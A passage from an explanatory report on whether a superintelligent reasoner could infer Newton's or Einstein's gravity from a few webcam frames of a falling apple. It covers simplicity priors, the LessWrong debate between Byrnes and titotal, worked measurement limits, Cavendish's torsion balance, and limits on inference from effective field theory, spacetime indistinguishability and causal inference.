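where $a$ and $b$ are constants. The part in brackets is the left-hand side of Einstein's equations. Matching Newton's theory for weak gravity fixes $a$, and $b$ gives the cosmological constant, a term that Einstein added in 1917. Anyone who accepts Lovelock's conditions has only two numbers left to find.

The other result starts from quantum theory, in which a force comes from the exchange of particles. Each kind of particle has a fixed spin, a measure of its built-in rotation. Gravity has a very long range, so its particle should have no mass. Its spin can't be 1, because spin 1 makes like charges repel, as in electromagnetism, while masses attract. Spin 0 gives attraction, but in the simplest version of the theory it doesn't bend light. Steven Weinberg showed in 1964 that massless particles with spin 3 or more can't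 produce a long-range force, which leaves spin 2.

A spin-2 field has to respond to energy, and it carries energy itself, so it must act on itself. The correction for this also carries energy and needs another correction, and so on without end. Stanley Deser showed in 1970 that the series adds up to Einstein's equations. Richard Feynman had presented the approach in lectures at Caltech in the early 1960s, imagining physicists on Venus who knew all about other fields but had only just discovered gravity. Those physicists would be in a much better position than a machine watching an apple, because they would already have relativity and quantum theory.

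These arguments depend heavily on their conditions. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity and in which everything falls at the same rate. Einstein and Adriaan Fokker showed the next year that it, too, could be written in terms of curved spacetime. It needs only one equation for the gravitational field, while Einstein's theory needs ten, so a reasoner who strongly favored simplicity might well have preferred it. Only observation could rule it out. Nordström's theory predicts that starlight doesn't bend near the Sun and that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly in the wrong direction.

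Lovelock's limit on derivatives also needs a justification. Terms with more derivatives are possible, but they have hardly any effect where gravity is weak. The physics blog Of Particular Significance attributes the extreme simplicity of Einstein's equations to gravity's weakness, and notes that the equations become much more complex in string theory. A preference for short equations therefore works unusually well for gravity but might fail for a stronger force.

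### Is general relativity simpler than Newton's theory?

Video of an ordinary falling apple fits Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's about equally well, so which theory is more probable after seeing the video depends on how probable each was before. Readers on LessWrong disagreed about which theory a simplicity prior would favour. The main disagreement was between Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, and titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who had argued that a webcam can't measure the effects that matter.

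Byrnes objected to treating Newton's theory as the default that general relativity has to overthrow. Both theories predict an inverse-square force, at least approximately, so observing such a force doesn't favour either. He suggested that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory, or simpler, for a mind as familiar with curved spaces as we are with flat ones. Titotal answered that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write and is much easier to compute. Someone programming a falling apple would use neither theory and just give it a constant downward acceleration.

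Byrnes replied that this confuses a short theory with a fast simulation. The simplicity prior gives more weight to laws that can be stated briefly, however long it takes to calculate their consequences. Physicists regard quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together, as elegant because its equations are short, though nobody knows a practical way to solve them in every case. Someone who believed general relativity would still use Newton's equations as a convenient approximation to simulate an apple.

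Byrnes is right about Solomonoff induction, which ignores running time. Even a prior that takes running time into account needn't change much. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, which adds only about 40 bits when a program takes a trillion times as many steps.

Titotal's better point was that the simplicity of general relativity depends on what the machine already knows. He conceded that the theory could count as simpler for someone with all the evidence Einstein had, but argued that it wouldn't for a machine with three frames and no reason to believe in special relativity. Byrnes agreed that general relativity is much more natural once there is strong evidence for special relativity, and said he wasn't defending the claim about three frames. By the end, they disagreed much less than they had at the start.

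Nobody has settled the remaining question by counting bits, and even a small difference would change the odds greatly. If general relativity takes 20 bits fewer than Newton's theory, it starts about a million times more probable. If it takes 500 bits more, it starts with odds of about $3 \times 10^{-151}$, and footage that both theories predict equally well can't improve them. It would be strange to say that a theory with those odds was under direct consideration. Changing the programming language could easily shift the difference by hundreds of bits, so Solomonoff induction can't give a clear answer about the apple until somebody chooses the language.

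### The camera, the planet and the apple

The few thousand bits for general relativity leave out most of what the reasoner has to describe. Besides Einstein's equations, a program that reproduces the video must specify the planet, the apple, the light, the camera, and the rule that turns light into a file. Participants in the LessWrong discussion called these extra parts "bridge rules", and one argued that they would be far more complex than the laws of physics.

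The observable universe has a volume of roughly $4 \times 10^{80}$ cubic metres and is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old, so picking out one cubic metre at one second takes about 330 bits. Describing what is there takes many more. The laws of physics don't determine that an apple tree grew in that spot or that somebody invented that model of webcam, because both depended on many chance events, and the program has to encode the outcomes that affect the picture.

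A shallow rule can produce the same frames with far fewer bits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the laws of physics take 5,000 bits and everything else needed to produce three frames takes a million. A rival program moves a red patch down a grid, increases the distance it moves by the same amount each frame, and stores the colours as a list. It takes 600,000 bits in total, so it has $2^{405,000}$ times the weight of the program that uses real physics. Its only law is constant acceleration, which is at best an effective law.

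More footage could reverse the ranking, since the physical program has to describe its camera and planet only once, while the shallow one needs new entries for every new shadow and moving leaf. If the physical program saved 1,000 bits per frame, it would overtake the shallow one after 405 frames, or about 14 seconds of ordinary video. The savings would last only as long as the camera kept recording new kinds of events. One defender of Yudkowsky's position allowed a megabyte for the bridge rules and thought that a gigabyte of video might be enough to infer the basic laws. That could be right, but the megabyte alone is eight million bits, which is probably more than three compressed frames contain.

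The complexity of describing the camera and the apple helps determine whether the reasoner believes in physics at all or only in patterns of pixels. It hardly affects the choice between Newton's theory and Einstein's, because both require the same description of these objects.

Einstein's other knowledge does affect that choice. He had James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, which grew out of decades of laboratory work with coils and magnets and contain a fixed speed for light. He also had special relativity, which he had built on those equations. Without these, even the idea of curved spacetime doesn't lead to his theory. The mathematician Élie Cartan showed in 1923 that Newton's gravity can also be written as the curvature of spacetime, with falling bodies following the straightest available paths and a single universal time for everyone. A mind that preferred geometric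 theories and knew only that everything falls alike could have settled on Cartan's version of Newton's gravity.

Another defence of Yudkowsky's claim needs no data about light. In 1910 the physicist Vladimir Ignatowski derived the equations of special relativity from the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity, together with the assumption that space has no special places or directions. His equations leave one number undetermined, a maximum speed that is the same for all observers. If that speed is infinite, they reduce to Newton's physics. A superintelligence could therefore reach special relativity as a hypothesis by reasoning alone, add curvature, and be considering general relativity before it saw the apple move. On this reading Yudkowsky is probably right, but the three frames contribute almost nothing. The machine would still have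 to find out whether the maximum speed is infinite or about 300,000 kilometres per second, and an apple a few frames into its fall is moving at less than one metre per second, too slowly for the frames to show the difference.

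## What a camera pointed at a falling apple can and cannot measure

The apple's low speed is one of several reasons why a video of its fall provides so little evidence about general relativity. In 2023 titotal, the computational physicist who argued with Byrnes about simplicity, went through the footage frame by frame and concluded that no amount of intelligence could derive even Newton's law of gravity from it. He took Yudkowsky to mean that a superintelligence would rank Newton's law among its top hypotheses after three frames of the apple, and would think general relativity fairly likely after one frame of the apple and one of some grass.

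Yudkowsky claimed less than this in his story on Read the Sequences, but the stronger claim is more useful to test. A monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equations by accident, as titotal says, but nobody could do much with them without a reason to believe them.

### What each frame adds

titotal starts by granting that the machine can turn the file into a picture, which is generous. In a contest that a LessWrong user based on Yudkowsky's story, readers had two weeks to work out what had produced a file of unexplained binary data, and they did it in two days. But the file used a standard format for storing numbers, and it contained every step of the short program behind it. One sceptic, in the discussion under *contest an alien message*, pointed out that the aliens in the story wanted people to decode their message, which isn't true of an arbitrary file. Webcam video is somewhere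 in between. It usually comes compressed, with most frames stored as changes to earlier ones, but it has plenty of regularities to find.

The first frame rules out every world that couldn't have produced it, though infinitely many remain. The second can show that the apple is a solid object, if it has turned slightly in the meantime. Suppose that an apple of radius $R$ turns through a small angle $\Delta\varphi$ about an upright axis. A spot level with its centre, at an angle $\theta$ from the line of sight, moves across the picture by about

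$$R\cos\theta\,\Delta\varphi$$

A spot facing the camera therefore moves twice as far as one that is 60 degrees round the side. Some spots disappear round one edge and new ones appear at the other, while nothing outside the red patch changes. A turning ball explains all of this with a handful of numbers. (Some readers thought that the shading would give away the apple's shape in the first frame.)

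The third frame reveals the acceleration, as in the alien message, and a few more make it likely that the acceleration is constant. Further frames soon add little, and titotal asks what frame 2,001 could add to the first 2,000. He compares the extra footage to a picture taken by a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with the lens cap on, which takes up far more space than a toy camera's picture but is no more informative.

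Yudkowsky thought that even one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass. If a blade sticks out sideways and sags slightly under its own weight, its tip drops by

$$\delta = \frac{\rho g A L^4}{8EI}$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the grass, $E$ is its stiffness, $L$ is the length of the blade, and $A$ and $I$ depend on its cross-section. A good picture might show the blade's dimensions and how far it sags. But the density, the stiffness and the strength of gravity matter only through the combination $\rho g/E$, so a blade twice as stiff in gravity twice as strong would look the same. titotal makes a similar objection in words: the camera can't reveal what the grass weighs or what holds it up, which depends partly on fluid-filled compartments inside its cells. A still picture also has no unit of time in it, so it can't give an acceleration at all.

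### Why two falling apples don't seem to attract each other

A video of two apples dropped side by side shows them falling at the same rate and ending up no closer together. Titotal argues that a machine that knew nothing about the Earth would take this as evidence against a law in which every object attracts every other.

The apples do attract each other, but far too weakly for a camera to detect. If each has a mass of 0.1 kilograms and their centres are half a metre apart, the force is

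$$F = \frac{(6.67\times10^{-11})\,(0.1)\,(0.1)}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7\times10^{-12}\text{ newtons}$$

Dividing the force by the mass of an apple gives an acceleration of about $2.7\times10^{-11}$ m/s². titotal has roughly the right force but gives an acceleration of $2\times10^{-12}$ m/s², apparently because he forgot to divide by the mass. With nothing else around, the apples would meet after about 30 hours, not the five days he gives. In the first ten seconds each would move 1.3 nanometres, not a tenth of a nanometre. His point still holds by a wide margin, because 1.3 nanometres is about a four-hundredth of a wavelength of green light, and an apple crosses a webcam's view in well under a second.

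A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, which is more than seven billion times the gravitational attraction between the two apples. Averaging over many videos wouldn't necessarily help, because two apples side by side change the flow of air between them, and this could draw them slightly together every time.

The video is evidence only against large values of the constant $G$, though, and not against Newton's theory, which leaves the value of $G$ open. If $G$ is small, some enormous mass outside the picture must be making the apples fall. titotal thinks Occam's razor counts heavily against a mass some 25 orders of magnitude greater than anything in view. But a simplicity prior would hardly penalise it, because $10^{25}$ takes only a few more bits to write than 10. If there is ground at the bottom of the picture, it is a modest assumption that the ground continues out of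 view.

Choosing the law this unseen planet follows would be harder. Its pull might be the same at every distance, weaken as the cube of the distance, or depend on something other than mass. An inverse-square law is a natural guess in three dimensions, because anything that spreads out evenly from a point covers an area that grows as the square of the distance. But the machine would need to observe gravity changing with distance to have any evidence for that law.

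### How Cavendish isolated the force

Measuring the gravitational attraction between small objects requires an apparatus that suppresses all other influences. The example in titotal's post is the experiment that the English scientist Henry Cavendish reported in 1798 in *Experiments to Determine the Density of the Earth*. He hung a six-foot wooden arm by its middle from a thin wire, with a two-inch lead ball hanging from each end. He then brought a lead weight of about 158 kilograms close to each ball, on opposite sides of the arm, so that both weights turned it in the same direction. John Michell, a clergyman, had devised the method but died before he could try it.

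The Earth pulls on the balls about 50 million times as hard as the weights do, but it pulls them straight down, which does nothing to turn the arm. Only the wire's resistance to twisting opposes the sideways pull. The wire that Cavendish used for most of the experiments was so slender that the arm took about seven minutes to swing from one side to the other. If a swing takes a time $N$, a steady sideways acceleration $a$ moves the ball's resting point by roughly

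$$x = a\left(\frac{N}{\pi}\right)^2$$

With $a$ at $2.1\times10^{-7}$ m/s² and $N$ at 421 seconds, this comes to nearly 4 millimetres. The arm turned by about a fifth of a degree. titotal writes that it turned by a 50-millionth of a degree, which nobody in 1798 could have seen, but that figure is the force as a fraction of the balls' weight.

A webcam could easily have filmed the arm of a torsion balance turning as weights attracted it. So the apple video is uninformative mainly because it shows the wrong objects, and a better camera wouldn't change this. Somebody also has to move the weights, because an arm that hangs still at a slight angle looks the same whether a weight is attracting it or the wire came to rest there.

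Cavendish also had to make sure that gravity was moving the arm. He shut the apparatus in a closed room, moved the weights from outside with a cord and pulley, and read the scale through telescopes. In early trials the arm kept drifting for up to an hour after he moved the weights. He checked whether the wire was slowly giving way, and then whether the weights had become magnetic, by turning them round and later replacing them with magnets. Neither explained the drift. Then he warmed the weights with lamps, and the arm moved 14 divisions of the scale instead of about three, though the weights felt barely warm. Air currents from the warmed weights had produced a false attraction nearly four times as strong as the real one. When he cooled the weights with ice, the drift reversed.

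It would have been very hard for Cavendish to separate the air's effect on the arm from gravity's just by watching, so he deliberately changed the temperature. He was measuring the strength of gravity and took Newton's law for granted. He considered whether gravity might follow a different law at such short distances, but saw no reason to believe it did. From the ratio of the lead balls' pull to the Earth's, he calculated that the Earth is 5.48 times as dense as water, close to the modern figure of 5.51.

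### Three frames in numbers

The following calculation of what a webcam could measure is original to this report. It assumes that the camera records 30 frames per second and that software locates the apple's centre to within 0.5 millimetres in each frame. That is slightly less than the width of one pixel if the picture is a metre wide and 1,280 pixels across.

The acceleration comes from the same formula as for the objects in the alien message, which counts the middle position twice. Independent errors of $\sigma_x$ in the three positions therefore combine to give

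$$\sigma_a = \frac{\sqrt{1^2+2^2+1^2}\;\sigma_x}{\Delta t^2} = \frac{\sqrt6\times0.0005}{(1/30)^2} \approx 1.1\text{ m/s}^2$$

This is 11% of $g$, so three frames are enough to show clearly that the apple is accelerating downwards. The machine would measure the acceleration in pixels per frame per frame, and would need to know the apple's size and the camera's frame rate to convert it to metres and seconds.

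More frames help a great deal at first. Twelve frames cover a fall of about 66 centimetres from rest and reduce the error to 0.025 m/s², or a quarter of one percent of $g$. Soon afterwards the apple leaves the picture. Reducing the error further requires filming more falls, and the error shrinks only as the square root of the number of clips.

The next thing to look for is whether gravity weakens with height, as Newton's law predicts. Near the ground it weakens by

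$$\frac{2g}{R} = \frac{2\times9.8}{6.4\times10^6} \approx 3\times10^{-6}\text{ m/s}^2\text{ per metre}$$

where $R$ is now the Earth's radius. To bring the average error down to the size of this effect, the machine would need about

$$\left(\frac{1.1}{3\times10^{-6}}\right)^2 \approx 10^{11}$$

three-frame clips. At a tenth of a second each, they would take over 400 years to record one after another. Twelve-frame clips would reduce the number to about 60 million, which sounds almost practical.

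Averaging only removes errors that vary randomly from clip to clip. Over a twelve-frame fall, air resistance reduces the measured acceleration in every clip by about 0.04 m/s², more than 10,000 times the effect the machine is looking for. The air also thins by about a hundredth of a percent per metre of height, so an apple dropped a metre higher would meet slightly less resistance. This would speed up its fall by roughly as much as the weaker gravity slowed it. The machine could easily conclude that gravity doesn't change with height, or that it gets stronger. Small changes in the camera's clock or lens as the camera warms up would cause similar errors.

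Even if the machine overcame all this and found the right figure, it would also need to know the planet's size to tell an inverse-square law from an inverse-cube law. A weakening of gravity by $3\times10^{-6}$ m/s² per metre of height fits an inverse-square law if the planet's radius is 6,400 kilometres, and fits an inverse-cube law equally well if the radius is 9,600 kilometres.

The same approach shows how little of the data bears on the question. If one theory predicts that gravity differs by $\delta$ between two heights and another predicts no difference, a measurement with error $\sigma$ at the second height provides, on average, this much evidence between them, even if the machine already knows $g$ exactly at the first:

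$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2\ln2} = \frac{(3\times10^{-6})^2}{2\times1.1^2\times0.69} \approx 5\times10^{-12}\text{ bits}$$

That is on the order of $10^{-11}$ bits per clip, and each clip contains about 66 million raw bits. At that rate, gathering the seven bits needed to go from even odds to 99% would take more than a trillion clips. The previous section's comparison of the size of a compressed frame with the length of a program for general relativity therefore greatly overstates what the machine could learn, because it treats the whole file as if it were about gravity.

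Distinguishing Newton's theory from Einstein's is much harder still. At the Earth's surface, relativistic corrections are about $7\times10^{-10}$ of $g$, so it would take more than $10^{16}$ three-frame clips to get the error that small by averaging. Even a perfect measurement of $g$ wouldn't be enough, because neither theory predicts $g$ without the planet's mass and radius. A machine that didn't know these could attribute the correction to a very slightly heavier planet.

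Astronomical measurements did separate the two theories. titotal gives the unexplained rotation of Mercury's orbit as 38 arcseconds per century. That was Urbain Le Verrier's estimate in 1859, and the accepted figure is 43. He concedes that the footage might help if it happened to include astronomical data in the background, but an ordinary webcam wouldn't record such data well enough. If its picture is 60 degrees wide, each pixel covers about 169 arcseconds, so a century of Mercury's anomaly would cover a quarter of a pixel at most. The bending of starlight at the edge of the Sun, 1.75 arcseconds, would cover a hundredth of a pixel.

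### Shadows, colour and living matter

Several of titotal's readers objected that he focused on the apple's motion, when most of the information in a real scene is elsewhere. Shadows show where the light comes from. Drops of water on the apple bend light, and the camera's lens bends blue light slightly more than red, which leaves coloured fringes around sharp edges.

One defender of Yudkowsky's position thought that a fairly ordinary programmer could take the first steps, given enough time and an uncompressed picture. The numbers in the file come in threes and almost repeat after every row, which suggests a grid with three values in each cell. The programmer could then try short programs that might have produced the grid. A basic ray tracer, which follows rays of light through an imaginary three-dimensional scene, takes only about 35 lines of code. A program that draws a scene with a red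 ball, a green floor, a blue sky and a lamp might match the picture better than any program of similar length that draws flat coloured patches.

This seems right, and it's a good reason to expect a superintelligence to learn much more from a picture than people would at a glance. But a ray tracer needs geometry and a few rules about reflection, and contains nothing about why apples fall. It would give the machine a good description of the scene but wouldn't help it choose between theories of gravity.

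Colour looks more promising, because the spectrum of hot objects led Max Planck to the first quantum theory in 1900. If the apple is in sunlight, the machine might try to reconstruct the Sun's spectrum, but this would be difficult because a webcam records only three numbers per pixel, each the total light that gets through a coloured filter. Infinitely many spectra give the same three totals, and the machine doesn't know which wavelengths the filters let through. A spectrograph, which spreads light out by wavelength, would give it a far better chance. titotal objects instead that the spectrum depends on temperature and the machine doesn't know what temperature is. This isn't convincing, since the machine could fit a curve with one adjustable number without having a name for the number.

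Other readers suggested working from light to Maxwell's equations and then to relativity. A webcam is badly suited to this too. Light crosses a metre in about 3.3 nanoseconds, while the camera takes a frame every 33 milliseconds, ten million times as long, so the footage can't show whether light's speed is finite.

The most ambitious reply starts from the fact that apples and grass exist. If the only laws were Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's electromagnetism, electrons would spiral into atomic nuclei almost instantly, so there would be no chemistry and no apples. A powerful enough mind could perhaps work through the simple sets of laws and keep only those that lead to living things with cameras. Nobody knows how to do this calculation for even one set of laws, but no known principle rules it out. If it worked, it would mostly provide evidence for quantum mechanics. It would provide much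 weaker evidence about gravity, because planets and stars can hold together under Newton's law as well as under general relativity. The calculation would also make almost no use of the apple's fall.

### The rocket and the animated apple

A camera inside an accelerating rocket would record the same three frames as a camera on the ground. titotal uses the rocket to show how many alternatives to Newton's law the machine would have to take seriously. His other examples are a ground that exerts a constant force on everything and a world where objects naturally accelerate unless something stops them.

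But the rocket also illustrates Einstein's equivalence principle. The world where objects naturally fall is also close to general relativity, in which a falling apple moves freely and the branch had been pushing it upwards. A mind that listed these alternatives and wondered why they all looked the same would already have some of Einstein's starting points. This supports Yudkowsky's literal claim about which theories the machine would consider, but it gives the machine no reason to prefer one of them, because they all fit the video.

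The machine would also have only rough evidence for the equivalence principle. If two apples fall side by side for twelve frames, the camera can compare their accelerations to within about a third of a percent, ignoring air resistance. Newton's pendulums did better, and Eötvös's measurements were millions of times more precise. The machine could also only guess from the apples' sizes that their masses differ, because the camera can't weigh them.

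Near the end of his post, titotal reveals that the two pictures he had invited readers to study are computer-generated. The apple comes from an animated video and the grass from a project in Blender, a 3D graphics program. Neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's was part of the code, and he concludes that nobody could have derived general relativity from the pictures. He also argues that an AI would have to consider any rules somebody could program into a simulation, because it might be in one itself. He says a programmer who only wanted a falling apple would find general relativity "a ridiculous waste of time and energy."

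The trick shows that a picture of an apple can be convincing without real gravity behind it, but a photograph of a real apple may still contain more information than the fake. Even the fakes have some connection with real physics, because the animators copied how real apples look. Readers also objected that the code for a realistic apple is longer than the laws of physics, which would count against the animation under a prior that favors shorter programs and ignores running time. If running time matters, the animation has the advantage, because an ordinary computer can draw an apple but can't calculate one from its atoms.

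Engineers often train robots and game-playing programs in simulated worlds, so an AI would have good reason to take seriously the possibility that the video was simulated. It could look for signs of a crude simulation, such as a texture that repeats exactly or shadows that don't match the light. If it found none in three frames, the video could still come from a simulation made carefully enough to show no flaws for a tenth of a second.

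## What observation cannot decide, however much there is of it

Many of the obstacles in the falling-apple video come from the webcam, and an observer with telescopes, spectrographs and centuries of recordings wouldn't face them. But several results in physics, mathematics and philosophy limit what any observer can decide from observation, however good the instruments. Some matter much more than others to a mind looking for physical laws.

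### Why deeper laws barely affect everyday energies

*The Hierarchy Problem* (2020) points out that physicists can describe the motion of a ball in a laboratory without modelling its atoms or the expansion of the universe. Effective field theory makes this idea precise: physicists list the particles light enough to appear at the energies they are studying, and treat everything heavier as a slight change in how those particles interact.

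In quantum theory, particles exert forces on one another by exchanging other particles. In a process with energy $E$, exchanging a massless particle contributes an amount proportional to $1/E^2$. Exchanging a particle of mass $M$, measured in the same units, contributes about $1/M^2$ if $M$ is much larger than $E$. If both particles interact equally strongly with matter, the heavy one's effect is therefore smaller by a factor of

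$$\left(\frac{E}{M}\right)^2$$

A particle of visible light has an energy of about 2 electronvolts. Physicists expect the quantum effects of gravity to become strong at the Planck energy, about $1.2\times10^{28}$ electronvolts. The square of the ratio of these energies is about $3\times10^{-56}$. An observer who tried to detect an effect of this size by averaging measurements, each with an error as large as the quantity being measured, would need about $10^{111}$ measurements. The observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms.

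Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved a general theorem of this kind in 1975. *Effective Theories with Dark Matter Applications* (2021) explains that any effect of heavy particles that doesn't shrink as their mass grows can be absorbed into the constants of the low-energy theory. Heavy particles might change the electron's charge, for example, but an observer at low energies measures only the total charge and can't tell what contributed to it. According to *TASI Lectures on Effective Field Theory and Precision Electroweak Measurements* (2010), this is why physicists build high-energy accelerators.

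Some deep physics is still visible at low energies. A tiny effect stands out if it breaks a rule that every stronger force obeys. When a neutron turns into a proton, it releases about a million electronvolts, but the particle responsible, the W boson, has a mass of 80 billion. The suppression factor is about $10^{-10}$, yet a free neutron lasts only about 15 minutes. No other force can change it into a proton, so no stronger effect hides the weak one. Physicists look for much heavier particles in the same way. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan holds 50,000 tonnes of water, which contains more than $10^{34}$ protons, and it could detect the decay of even a few. Nobody has confirmed a decay.

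*Higgs Effective Field Theories* (2016) describes another exception, in which a broken symmetry connects heavy particles to light ones, so the heavy ones' effects need not fade. In the early 1990s, physicists at CERN estimated the top quark's mass from collisions with too little energy to produce one. Physicists at Fermilab found the particle in 1995, with a mass close to that estimate.

The gravitational attraction between two protons is about $10^{36}$ times weaker than their electrical repulsion. We can still observe gravity because the Earth's roughly $4\times10^{51}$ protons and neutrons all attract, while its positive and negative charges almost exactly cancel. Quantum mechanics also has observable effects at low energies. Rearranging the outer electrons of an atom takes a few electronvolts, about as much as a particle of visible light carries, so quantum mechanics determines the colours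 of things and whether matter is stable.

Decoupling therefore hides whatever lies beneath general relativity and quantum theory much more thoroughly than it hides those two theories. *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology* (2025) uses effective field theory to explain why cosmologists may never be able to choose between certain theories. Two expansions of a theory can agree up to some level of precision and differ only beyond it.

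### How small details wash out

Observers can also lose information when many small events add up. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, studied particles that hop at random along a line of sites. Seven numbers give the chance that a particle stays where it is or moves to one of the six nearest sites. After one hop, an observer can find all seven by counting the particles at each site. After many hops, the counts mainly show how fast the particles multiply, drift and spread out.

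Consider two rules for hopping. Under the first, a particle stays put 20% of the time and moves one site left or right 40% of the time each. Under the second, it stays put 50% of the time, moves one site each way 20% of the time, and moves two sites each way 5% of the time. Both rules give no drift and the same rate of spreading. After $t$ hops, the particles form nearly the same bell curve under either rule, and for large $t$ each particle's position provides only about

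$$\frac{1}{48\ln 2}\left(\frac{1.875}{t}\right)^2 \text{ bits}$$

of evidence about which rule is true. (The 1.875 is the difference between the rules in kurtosis, which measures how often a particle makes unusually large moves.) If the first rule is true, watching about 13 particles make a single hop provides the seven bits needed for 99% confidence. Someone who sees the particles only after 100 hops needs about 660,000 of them, and after 10,000 hops about 6.6 billion.

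Machta and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of a magnet with 13 adjustable numbers. As they looked at fewer of the sites on its grid, only the temperature and the external magnetic field stayed easy to infer. In models from other fields, including biology, the combinations of numbers that were hardest to infer needed about ten billion times as much data as the easiest. Machta and colleagues conclude that nobody could infer the angle between the bonds in a water molecule from how fast something diffuses.

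This limit applies to coarse data, not to observation in general. Anyone who can see single hops avoids it, and Machta and colleagues note that it needn't arise in experiments designed to measure one number at a time. Someone with the right theory can also learn a lot from coarse data. In 1905 Einstein derived a formula that connects the spreading of tiny grains in water to the number of molecules in a given amount of matter. Jean Perrin then watched such grains through a microscope and calculated that number, which convinced most of the remaining sceptics that atoms exist.

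### Regions that nobody can see

Some facts leave no trace in an observer's data, because light from the relevant places never arrives. Malament, a philosopher of physics, gave a simple example in 1977. He imagined a universe that has one dimension of space and expands so fast that even someone who lived forever could see only a strip of a certain width. If we cut out a strip of that width and glue its edges together, we get a second universe, in which space closes on itself. Everyone in either universe sees the same things, so nobody can find out whether space is infinite.

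Malament suspected that nearly every possible spacetime has a counterpart like this, and Manchak proved it in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?* (2009). Everything an observer at any point in the original could have seen has an exact copy somewhere in the counterpart. To build the counterpart, Manchak takes infinitely many copies of the original, cuts slits in regions that the relevant observers can't see, and joins the copies through the slits into a chain. The only exceptions are "causally bizarre" spacetimes, where all of spacetime is visible from some point. This requires paths that lead back into their own past.

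*Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe* (Linford, 2026) applies such constructions to the question of whether physical reality as a whole had a beginning. The inhabitants of any spacetime that began, in Linford's sense, could not distinguish it from one that didn't. The evidence for a hot, dense early universe still stands, since both spacetimes contain it.

The chains look contrived. *Observations and predictions from past lightcones* (2021) notes that they contain infinitely many holes. In *Careful with Those Scissors, Eugene! Against the Observational Indistinguishability of Spacetimes* (2021), Fano and Cinti propose a condition for physically reasonable spacetimes that Manchak's examples fail. But a contributor to Leiter Reports' *Philosopher JB Manchak discusses. Curious whether other philosophers of science concur?* (2025) argues that we would have to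 add some such assumption about the universe as a whole, and that no data we have collected could justify it.

Both sides can agree that the theorem is about the shape of the universe, not its laws. Manchak's two spacetimes obey the same local laws, including Einstein's equations, so a superintelligence could know every law of physics and still not know which spacetime it lived in. *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016) adds that working cosmologists worry more about rival accounts of the early universe than about its overall shape.

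### Seeing and doing

Observation alone also cannot always show what causes what, and this limit matters more to a machine that will act on what it learns. Suppose that two lamps, A and B, are always either both on or both off, and are on half the time. In one possible circuit, A switches at random and B copies it. In another, B switches at random and A copies it. If the copying is instantaneous, recordings of the two circuits are statistically identical, however long they are. But if someone holds A off by hand, B will go off in the first circuit and keep switching at random in the second.

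The causal hierarchy theorem shows that cases like this are the rule. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a system by a set of mechanisms, each of which sets one variable using some of the others and some random influences. It proves that for almost all such systems, observational data can't settle every question about what would happen if somebody intervened, however much data and computing power are available. "Almost all" means that if someone chose the system's numbers at random, the probability of choosing an exception would be zero.

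A medical example shows how badly an observer can go wrong. In an imaginary population, 74% of the people who take a drug survive a disease, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if doctors gave everyone the drug, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. A quarter of the population has natural resistance to the disease, and nearly all of these people have high blood pressure as a result. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug to people with high blood pressure. The drug helps people with resistance but kills everyone else.

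Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, measures in bits what observation leaves undecided. One of his systems has a central switch and two layers of further switches. If each layer has ten switches, there are 100 possible links between the layers, each of which may or may not exist. All $2^{100}$ possible circuits produce the same observations, in which the switches are either all on or all off. If someone picks a circuit at random, a learner who only watches has at most one chance in $2^{100}$ of working out what every intervention would do, however long they watch. Ten experiments are enough if each one holds a different switch in the first layer off and gives exact results.

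Assumptions can take the place of experiments. Emadi shows that the gap nearly disappears if the observer knows which variables directly affect which, the random influences are independent, and every combination of values sometimes occurs. Physics also provides such assumptions. Suppose B's lamp always changed slightly after A's. An observer who knew that effects don't come before their causes could rule out the circuit in which A copies B, but not one in which a hidden timer switches both.

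Someone who knows the mechanism can work out the effect of any intervention, and Bareinboim and colleagues mention Newtonian physics as a field where this may be feasible. Newton explained how a cannonball fired fast enough from a mountaintop would circle the Earth, although nobody put an object into orbit until 1957. His confidence depended on assuming that a cannonball follows the same law as the Moon. The causal hierarchy theorem therefore allows a superintelligence to learn the effects of actions from observation, but only with assumptions that the observations can't supply.

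### Equations that are hard to extract

Even when the data do determine a law, finding it may take too long. Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2010), in *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard*, considered an experimenter who can prepare a system in any starting state, wait, and then measure anything. The complete results for one waiting time form a table of numbers, $E$. The law that governs the system from moment to moment is another table, $L$, and when the waiting time is one unit the two are related by

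$$E = e^{L}$$

To find $L$, the experimenter has to take a logarithm, which has many possible values. A film of a wheel has the same ambiguity. If the wheel seems to have made a quarter-turn between two frames, it may have made one and a quarter turns, or two and a quarter. A complicated system resembles many wheels turning at once, and only some combinations of extra turns, or possibly no combination, give a legitimate law. If each of 400 wheels might have made either zero or one extra turn, there are about $10^{120}$ combinations to check, which is Lloyd's estimate of the number of operations the universe has ever performed.

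Cubitt and colleagues proved that working out a system's equations of motion from measurements is NP-hard, so a fast method for doing it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. More data or experiments wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes the best possible data.

But NP-hardness only concerns the worst cases. Cubitt and colleagues' method works for small systems, including those in every quantum experiment of this kind done by then. They also point out that the equations of fundamental theories may have to meet extra conditions that simplify them. Their result is therefore a better reason to expect trouble with a large, noisy device than with a fundamental law such as gravity.

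### Theories that nobody has thought of

Philosophers call it underdetermination when several theories fit all the available data equally well. In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out one source of it. A prediction rests on many assumptions, so when it fails, we can't tell from the failure alone which assumption is wrong.

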